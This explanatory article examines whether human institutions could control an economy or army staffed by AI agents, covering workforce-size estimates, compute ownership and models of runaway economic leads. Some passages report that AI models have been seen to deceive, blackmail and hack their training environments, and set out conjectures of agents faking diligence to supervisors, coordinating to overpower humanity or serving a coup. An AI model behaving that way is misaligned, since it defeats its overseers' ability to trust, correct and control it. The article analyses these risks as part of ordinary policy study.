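# Could human institutions keep control over an economy or military staffed by vast numbers of AI systems?

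## What would an AI-staffed economy or army be, and what would it mean to control it?

An AI-staffed economy or army is one in which computer programs do most of the work that now takes employees, officials and soldiers, such as writing software, keeping accounts, running experiments, planning supply routes, reading satellite pictures and steering drones. No such economy or army exists. The idea has moved from fiction into policy debate because a company that has trained a capable artificial intelligence (AI) system can run many copies of it at once, limited mainly by how many computer chips the company has. A person with enough chips could therefore command a very large workforce without hiring anyone. Laws, elections, boards of directors and chains of command developed around human workers, and it is an open question whether they would still restrain such a person.

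### Workers that can be copied

An AI workforce would be made up of AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a computer, with little human direction, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. For example, a chatbot can explain how to book a flight, while an agent can search for flights, compare them, fill in the passenger's details and complete the booking once the customer approves (Shivam, 2026, *AI in 2026*).

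An AI-staffed economy or army would depend on AI models. A model is essentially a very large table of numbers (its parameters) that a computer uses to turn text, images or other data into an output. Engineers make an agent by putting a model in a loop, in which a program carries out the model's output as an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and feeds the result back to the model as new input. The loop repeats until the task is done or somebody stops it.

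Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at the time, is expensive because finding the right parameters occupies a great many specialised chips for weeks or months. The finished parameters are stored in a file, which costs almost nothing to duplicate. To run another copy of the model, the owner loads the parameters onto more chips or gives another task to chips that already hold them. Running a copy takes far less compute (the processing capacity of AI chips) than training the model did, so an organisation can run many copies on the chips it used for training. Some developers keep the file to themselves and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the file, making the model an open-weight model, which anyone with enough chips can run.

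An AI workforce differs from a human one in several ways that affect control. Its owner enlarges it by buying or renting chips. An army that wants ten thousand more human analysts must spend years finding, vetting and training them, while an owner with idle chips could start ten thousand more AI copies within days and switch them off just as fast. The copies don't need sleep or leave.

They also share the same training. A thousand human accountants make scattered mistakes, because they learned their trade in different places from different people. A thousand copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake in the same circumstances, and a trick that fools one of them will probably fool the rest. (The same uniformity has an attraction for the owner, who can correct a fault once and have the correction appear everywhere.)

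Finally, an agent has no life outside its task. A clerk or a sergeant has a family, a home town, a reputation among colleagues, a vote and perhaps a union membership, and these ties give people reasons to refuse an order, leak a document or go on strike. An agent refuses an instruction only because its developers trained it to, or because the training had an effect they did not intend.

### Where the question comes from

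In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether one AI project could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. He called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Forethought, 2025). Bostrom was thinking of a system vastly more intelligent than any person, able to hack computers across the world, manipulate people and invent weapons.

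Readers disputed this from the start. In an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant offered as a precedent the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred well-equipped men defeated millions. Others answered that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in ability could produce a decisive lead, especially if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget whose productivity rose a thousandfold would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought it more likely that somebody would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would get away with stealing everyone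 else's. This last argument assumes that states keep control of military force, so it is much weaker if the firm's AI systems also staff the army.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, based the argument on the number of AI systems rather than their brilliance. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on his blog Cold Takes, he supposed AI systems no more capable than a person working remotely from a computer. He argued that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year, and that a population of that size could overpower humanity if its members coordinated against it. He left aside why they would do so. He compared them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who set out to bring down civilisation using only the internet, which he thought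 most readers would agree was worth worrying about.

The best-known name for the idea is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer and to work alone for hours, days or weeks. The hardware used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, separately or together. The essay is mostly about curing disease and escaping poverty, but it also describes limits on what such a country could do. Cells take time to grow, some questions lack data, chaotic systems stay unpredictable, and people and laws are slow to change. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little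 from more pilots. Similarly, an AI-staffed army could have millions of staff officers and still be short of shells. Amodei expected the AI systems to find ways around many of these limits in time, but never all of them.

In January 2026, Amodei took a darker view in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He repeated his definition and asked what a national security adviser should fear if a country of 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. Amodei has a stake in the subject, since his company is trying to build what he describes. But his scenario raises the question of who would give the country its orders, which Karnofsky had set aside.

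### Three tests of control

A government that promises to keep AI "under control" may have any of three conditions in mind.

*Obedience* means that the AI systems do what their owners or commanders order. Engineers and supervisors are mainly responsible for ensuring it. Obedience fails when a system goes beyond its assigned task, conceals what it has done, or pursues something its owner or commander never asked for.

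*Accountability* means that those owners and commanders themselves answer to courts, legislatures, boards or voters. Much of the argument about AI companies in autumn 2026 was about accountability. In September, Amodei called for slower development and offered a plan for regulating the industry. Karpf (2026) responded in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* by asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection would stand even if Anthropic's models did exactly what Anthropic told them.

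*Contestability* means that outsiders can keep up with, bargain with or resist whoever commands the AI workforce. The outsiders may be rival firms, other states or a country's own citizens, and what protects one group may not protect another. Amodei, for example, imagines several powers, each with its own powerful AI, none able to overcome the others. Each of those governments could still repress its own citizens, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with.

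A hypothetical case shows how widely the results of these tests can differ. A republic replaces its 50,000 soldiers with drones and AI staff officers, which carry out every order from the president's office and take orders from nobody else. The president then loses an election and orders them to seal off the parliament and the constitutional court. In the old army, that order would have passed through generals, colonels and sergeants, some of whom might have refused it, stalled or called a journalist. Now no human has to pass it on. Because the machines obey the president completely, no judge or legislator can hold the president to account. Whether anyone can still contest the outcome depends on how much money and how many weapons and machines the provinces, neighbouring states and citizens have.

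Suppose the manufacturer had trained the machines to refuse any order against parliament. The court would be safer that afternoon, but the republic's army would then be following a rule written by a private company, and somebody would have to hold the company to account for what else it had written. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons and AI strategists is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without other humans' cooperation. He suggests oversight that might involve branches of government other than the executive.

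### Two dangers

AI systems may escape their owners' control, and the owners may become unaccountable to everyone else. Amodei lists these risks separately, as "autonomy risks" and "misuse for seizing power", and assessing them requires different evidence.

On the danger that AI systems escape, he argues that models develop odd behaviours for many reasons, that some of those behaviours will be persistent and destructive, and that the damage they can do grows with the models' abilities. This claim is weaker than two confident positions he rejects, and harder to dismiss. The first is that a system trained to follow instructions can no more develop a dangerous impulse than a robot vacuum cleaner can. He replies that developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat by hacking their software environments, and that training a model is more like growing something than building it.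 The second is that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. He considers this a vague argument about incentives that people have mistaken for a proof.

Obedience is also hard to verify from outside. Karnofsky describes agents that exploit security holes in a company's servers to create "fakery", so that they appear to every human to be working hard to make the company money while they are really using its machines for their own ends. This is a conjecture about future systems, but it means that a long record of good behaviour would be weaker evidence of obedience than it looks, at least for systems capable enough to know what their supervisors check.

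The owners of AI systems could be dangerous even if the systems work as intended. Amodei writes that autocrats have always had to rely on other people to carry out their orders, that there are limits to how inhumane those people are willing to be, and that an AI-enabled autocracy would not have those limits. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI, then about undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and then about AI companies, including his own. In an essay he calls speculative, Davidson considers a small group that stages a coup in the United States and has obedient AI systems automate the government and much of the economy. The group could then stop the sales and exchanges through which other countries would normally copy American technology, which is very hard to do today because American firms compete with each other. The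 loss of accountability within the United States would then also make its power harder for other countries to contest.

Reducing the risk that AI systems escape control can increase the risk that one owner dominates, and vice versa. Training agents to follow their owner more faithfully makes them less likely to escape, but it also gives the owner a more dependable instrument. Publishing capable models makes it harder for one owner to dominate, but it also creates more places from which a faulty system could escape. People could also lose control without any system escaping, by choosing to hand over decisions. In *AI #197*, a December 2026 newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that many people in the field had said they opposed handing the future over to AI, and that many also expected very strong pressure to do so once superintelligent systems exist.

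### How far AI had come by late 2026

In late 2026, some of the clearest evidence of what an AI workforce looks like came from AI companies' own research departments. In a November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Infobae (2026), in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación*, reported from the same document that agents did 5.7 working days of work per researcher each calendar day, eleven times the level in May, and that two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. OpenAI was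 measuring itself, and it cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Some researchers complained of sloppy output that needed close review. OpenAI had written in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that people still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. This is well short of a country of geniuses, but the trend worried some of those in charge. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain" and proposed legal speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams (2026), in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, replied that slowing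 down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

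## How many AI workers could be run, and how much would they get done?

Estimates of the size of an AI workforce all come from one division:

*number of workers = compute available ÷ compute that one worker needs*

Analysts know fairly well how many AI chips there are, because the chips are expensive and companies disclose a good deal about what they buy. They know much less about how much work those chips could do. Depending on how they estimate it, the same chips could do the work of a mid-sized city's workforce or a large country's.

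### One company's chips, counted three ways

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips and money going into AI, did this calculation for OpenAI. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for inference, which means running finished models. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. Chips rarely run at full speed, and Epoch assumed that these ran at 5 to 30% of it. On that assumption, OpenAI could perform about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day.

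Some earlier estimates used the human brain as the measure of a worker. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, each worker needs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. OpenAI could have run about 116,000 such workers, which Epoch rounds to 100,000. Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, so this estimate could be far too high or too low. It is also not based on how much compute existing AI systems use.

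Epoch instead counted tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations to produce one token, so OpenAI's chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. Traffic data gave a similar estimate of about 20 trillion, based on ChatGPT sending about four billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus an allowance for customers who reach the model through their own software. Epoch settled on 19 trillion. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to about 80 million workers.

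Most of the gap between 100,000 and 80 million workers comes from the amount of computation assumed per token. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and thinks at about eight tokens a second uses more than 10¹⁴ operations per token. GPT-5 used about 5 × 10¹¹, or some 200 times fewer. The remaining factor of three arises because the brain calculation assumes each worker runs 24 hours a day, while the token calculation assumes eight.

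Eighty million is too many if an AI gets less done per token than a person does. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, timed skilled people on software tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. On tasks that took a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate, matching an eight-hour day would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's 19 trillion would cover 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches, Epoch got a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

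The estimates of 80 million and 7 million assume the same chips and tokens, and differ only in how many machine tokens it takes to replace a human one. That rate varies with the task. GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would spend thinking about it, but may use many more to fix a bug. Epoch describes its result as around 500 times the brain-based estimate of 100,000, though 7 million is about 70 times that estimate and 80 million is 800 times. The exact multiple hardly matters, because the top of the confidence interval is 750 times the bottom.

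Earlier writers estimated the number of copies by dividing the compute used for training by the compute needed to run one copy. Karnofsky used this method in 2022 to estimate that several hundred million copies could run for a year. *Counting AGIs*, a review of such estimates, quotes an interview in which Tom Davidson estimated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing ten words a second. He expected 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. These estimates apply to the first weeks after a training run, when the developer's chips are free and nobody else has the model. They will be too low for a company that keeps many more chips for its customers than it used for training.

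### Counting by memory

By 2026 the number of operations a chip performs had become a poor guide to how many agents it can run. An agent that works for hours builds up a long record of the files it has opened, the commands it has tried and the results. The chip has to keep a processed version of that record (the cache) in fast memory and read it for every new token, so it can run short of memory while it still has spare computing capacity. Rereading the record also inflates token counts. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, more than 85% of the tokens agents used came from cached prompts, which are text the model has already processed.

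Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could be run from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They took the projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips it could equip, and multiplied that by the number of agents one GB300 can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the programming tools Claude Code and Codex.

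In the full report summarised by Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Jason Li estimates a total of 33 to 171 million concurrent agents running frontier models. Working all 168 hours of the week, they would log as many hours as 140 to 700 million employees working about 40 hours each. The United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, working as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees, roughly the world's population.

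These totals depend heavily on how many agents a chip can serve at once, which has only recently been measured. The testing company Artificial Analysis announced a benchmark for this in June 2026, according to its *All articles* page. The benchmark replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many a system can serve at once without falling below a set standard of service. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that one GB300 served 57.5 agents, about 41 times as many as the 1.4 served by one H200, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch's own index puts the GB300 at only eight times the H200, as the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch's calculation assumes agents that already have 262,000 tokens in the cache and process about 1,000 new ones per request.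 When Epoch checked its index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. Uncertainty about how many agents a chip can serve could easily put an estimate of the world's AI workforce off by a factor of two or more.

Li and Bye counted all the memory that manufacturers will ship, regardless of its use. Some of the chips will be used to train models or select advertisements, and others will sit unused until a data centre has power for them. Customers may also not want so many agents. If 20% of the compute served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would take in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. But if their revenues kept growing fivefold annually, which is faster than companies of their size have ever grown, they would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye conclude that there may be a glut of agents.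 That would be bad for investors, but it would also give the chips' owners a large amount of idle labour to use as they pleased.

The potential workforce is growing quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents, across all AI chips sold, had grown almost twice as fast as the capacity for arithmetic, which rose by a factor of 2.6. Epoch expects this growth to slow because Nvidia's next platform should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2. Software adds to the growth from hardware. In a September report for Epoch AI, Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, an owner satisfied with last year's performance could run about thirteen times as much AI for the same money.

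### Why a running agent is not a worker

Epoch's 2025 figure of 7 million workers for OpenAI counts them only "on the tasks that AIs are able to perform today", and a job contains many tasks. An accountant whose software prepares every tax return still has to get the receipts from the client. The gap between doing tasks and doing whole jobs had narrowed by late 2026 but not closed. In a November test, listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on its index of AI capabilities. Epoch is one small employer with unusually demanding work, but its test is a more direct measure of whether an agent can replace a colleague than an exam with fixed answers.

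Agents also become less dependable as tasks get longer. METR measures this with a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reported horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the recent figures by up to a fifth. By May, METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

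An agent with a 16-hour horizon fails about half of its 16-hour tasks, so the figure doesn't show that it can be left alone for two working days. Suppose the agent is equally likely to make a ruinous mistake in every hour of a task. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then 0.5 raised to the power *t*/16. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real agents don't fail at such a steady rate, and they sometimes catch their own mistakes, but the example shows how much the usable horizon shrinks when a task demands high reliability. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, where a computer can often check the answer.

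Unreliability matters less when work is easy to check. Epoch AI estimated that an hour's worth of debugging cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. At that price, an owner can pay for several attempts and keep one that passes the tests. But someone has to read a legal opinion or a target list to find out whether it is right, so the number of useful agents for such work may depend on the number of competent readers.

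Other work includes slow physical steps, as Amodei pointed out, which limit how much agents can speed it up. If agents take over a share *p* of the time a project needs and do that part *s* times faster, the whole project goes 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times faster. If a laboratory spends 80% of its time on analysis and writing and the rest on growing cell cultures, it would work only five times faster even if agents did the analysis and writing instantly. The same limit applies to AI research when agents must wait for chips to finish a training run.

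Agents may also struggle to divide the work. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well they can split up a problem, coordinate, and combine their results. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, has a leading company running about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, on only 6% of its compute. That equals 50 million people in total hours of thought. But if a proof has 100 steps and each depends on the one before, one copy thinking at 50 times human speed would finish it much sooner than 50 copies thinking at human speed. The forecast assumes superintelligent systems and large savings in the compute needed to run them, and neither was certain in late 2026.

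### What AI labour has produced so far

The AI companies measure their own research most closely, since that is where they use agents most. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" under 1% of its AI research and development in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. The rise is steep, but the level is debatable because Anthropic had its own models do the rating and "leading" a piece of work is a looser idea than finishing it. OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. But Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents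 completed successfully.

Outside researchers tested the claim by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers (Kirgis et al., 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol led to a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the agents in this study could build experiments but were much less able to judge what would make them worth building, and a count of agents doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of work.

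Commercial software also shows a gap between activity and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). By the formula above, coding at 2.8 times the old speed and releases at 1.3 times would imply that coding had been only about a third of the work of a release. This estimate is rough because 180% is the top of a range, but it fits what programmers say about their jobs, where somebody also has to decide what to build, test it, get it approved and persuade people to use it. Companies may in time reorganize this work around agents, but until they do, doubling the number of agents will fall well short of doubling output.

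AI is already replacing some human work outside the technology industry. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults, and one in five said AI now did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor. The survey counted anyone who had shifted even a little such work to AI, so it doesn't measure how many hours of human work AI has replaced.

### Who holds the chips

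No single owner controls all the compute that could run AI workers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025, including for research and training. The last column divides each median estimate by 16 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch considers a plausible figure for all the AI compute in operation at the time.

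| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | Approximate share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

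The world total is uncertain. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but if chips take six months to go into service, only 12 million were running. Either way, the five developers together probably had less than half, or very close to half. Smaller AI companies, users of open-weight models, and systems that recommend videos or generate images probably used much of the rest.

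Epoch AI (2026) converts chips to H100-equivalents by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, which does not account for memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, made up half of the world's peak compute in mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity to run agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Two companies with equal entries in the table could therefore run quite different numbers of agents.

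OpenAI held 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025 and used about half of it for inference. If a company had the same share of the chips shipped through 2027 and used half of them to run agents, it could run very roughly 2 to 13 million frontier-model agents at once. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the payroll of the world's largest employer at 2.1 million people, and the combined workforce of all the frontier AI companies in 2025 at about 10,000.

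AI companies often do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that cloud companies own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. These cloud companies include Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company, but its laboratory DeepMind is listed below OpenAI in the table because Google rents out much of this compute and uses more of it for advertising and recommendations. Rivals also rent to each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis belonging to SpaceX's AI business. It was paying up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a neighbouring site. In principle, an owner can cut off a customer that misbehaves, leaving it without its AI workers, but an owner earning billions from the lease has a strong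 reason not to.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a growing share of the world's AI computing capacity. Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI found that its spending was rising faster than OpenAI's. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples, would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

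Epoch did not offer this as a forecast. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Once the leading companies had taken up most of the existing supply, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the industry more than doubled that spending every year. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

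## Could AI labour give a company or country an economic lead that others cannot close?

Economic leads usually shrink. Japan, South Korea and China all grew faster than the United States for decades, largely because they could adopt technology that others had already developed. AI labour might break this pattern, because the owner of a large AI workforce could keep spending its earnings on more AI workers, and a rival that started with less might never catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic hold a growing share of the world's AI chips, which such a workforce would need to run.

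### How a larger economy could pull away

Tom Davidson gives a simple version of this argument in his essay for Forethought. Today a country can use its output to build factories and roads, but it cannot quickly add people, and extra factories are of little use without workers to run them. Davidson supposes that robots can do physical labour and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any mental work a person can. A country could then spend its output on chips and machines that do the work of extra people, and spend what they produce on still more chips and machines. He expects the growth rate to rise as a result, though he acknowledges that most economists expect no large increase even with AGI.

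When two economies grow at the same steady rate, neither gains on the other. American output is about eight times British output, and at equal growth rates it would still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson replaces steady growth with this equation:

*Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)*

Here *Y₀* is output at the start and *t* is the number of years. The economy's growth rate is *k* times its current output, so a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Suppose the world consists of two blocs that don't trade with or copy each other. One starts with an output of 60 and the other with 40, and *k* is 1/1200.

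| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 5% | 3.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 10% | 5% | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 20% | 6.7% | 75% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 50% | 8.3% | 86% |

The follower does well by ordinary standards but still falls behind. It follows the leader's path exactly ten years late, reaching 60 in year 10 and 120 in year 20. A ten-year delay makes fairly little difference when output grows by 2 or 3% a year. If output doubles every two years, ten years is five doublings, so the leader is 32 times as large.

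The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 20, so it must stop being accurate before then. But the argument still holds if growth becomes very fast before it reaches physical limits. Davidson says output would have to double every couple of years, compared with about every 30 years in recent history.

### Trade, suppliers and copying

The leader in this example starts with more than half of world output, and no country has that much. The United States produces about a quarter. If the countries producing the other three-quarters traded freely among themselves, they would be the larger bloc, and the United States would fall behind. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could itself raise the US share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold around the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar relative gain would take the United States to about 70%. The comparison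 is loose, since Britain's share rose from about 1% to 8% over four centuries, and 8% is far from most of the world economy. An alliance could reach the leader's position much more easily, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

A leader that stopped trading would also lose its suppliers. The most advanced chips depend on the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print them, and on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and it would recover within months if growth was fast enough. The threat of a break might be enough to win it favourable terms.

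This reply depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the rest of the world, which kept ASML and TSMC, loses only half. Each side is left with 20% of the original world output, and the leader has lost its advantage. Davidson considers a gradual separation more likely than a sudden one, which would reduce the leader's losses but give everyone else time to prepare.

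Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. Instead of discovering new technology itself, a follower can buy the leader's product, take it apart and hire people who know how it works. When OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, it published a graph showing that the model did better the longer it ran. Davidson thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. A country that sells access to its AI also lets foreigners train their own models on the output.

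The leader's own companies would have strong reasons to spread the technology. Even with plentiful AI labour, the United States would need factories, raw materials and human physical labour, most of which are elsewhere. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to build advanced robots with the machines already in German factories. The robots are then in Germany, where local engineers can study them and the government can tax them. If several American AI companies were competing for the contract, the Germans might keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid some of its companies' most profitable sales and risk losing the business to Chinese competitors.

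Copying may not be fast enough to keep a follower close to the leader. Suppose a follower always needs two years to reproduce a new technology. If the leader's economy doubles every 14 years, a two-year lag leaves the follower with about 10% less output. If it doubles every six months, the same lag is four doublings, and the follower has one-sixteenth of the leader's output. Copying therefore protects the follower only if it speeds up as growth does. It might, if the follower has AI engineers nearly as good as the leader's to do the reverse engineering. A country relying on human engineers would probably finish copying a machine long after the leader had replaced it.

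Members of a bloc that plans to outgrow the rest of the world also risk being left behind later by a smaller bloc among them. Davidson illustrates this with 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to form the first bloc. Davidson finds this objection interesting but not decisive, because a shared ideology might hold an alliance together and a single country's government could stop half of its economy from splitting off.

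Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends its existing restrictions on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power might make the same effort for its own benefit. Excluding other democracies would make everyone poorer, including Americans, many of whom it would offend. He is "pretty unsure" whether other countries copying the technology would keep the leader below 90% of world output.

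He also considers how a temporary lead could become permanent. Once the leader runs out of new things to discover, followers will eventually catch up by copying, unless the leader has already taken something they can't copy. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead would keep its advantage after its technology had spread. This depends on space industries that nobody has built, and on other countries letting one country claim the resources.

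### Could a single company do it?

Davidson thinks one company is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world, but calls the possibility "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else, then buying up most of the world's chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all the world's AI labour. But producing goods also requires physical equipment, and the world's factories, machines and buildings are worth about $400 trillion.

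The company could not buy that much, so it would have to build equipment that makes more equipment. Davidson generously assumes it starts with $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If the machinery doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion by then, more than everything the rest of the world owns. But Davidson estimates that soon after AGI arrives, robots and factories would take about a year to double. At that rate the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months, less than half a percent of the world's stock. He later decided that the calculation should start after a period of very fast AI progress, when the company would have better robot designs, and that the scenario was more plausible than he had first thought.

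A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers can refuse any sale that would teach a competitor too much, while a government has to police thousands of firms that want to sell. But a company trying to grow so quickly would also need minerals, factories and know-how that belong to others, who could charge a high price for them. A government could also hardly ignore the company's growing industrial power, because factories that build robots can also build weapons.

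### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

Davidson assumes accelerating growth and asks what could stop the leader. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, instead modelled both the follower's copying and the compounding of the leader's advantage to see which effect is stronger. Sytsma uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean a self-reinforcing lead that keeps widening whatever the follower can realistically do. This is a lead in resources, and does not by itself mean that the leader can or will give orders to anyone else.

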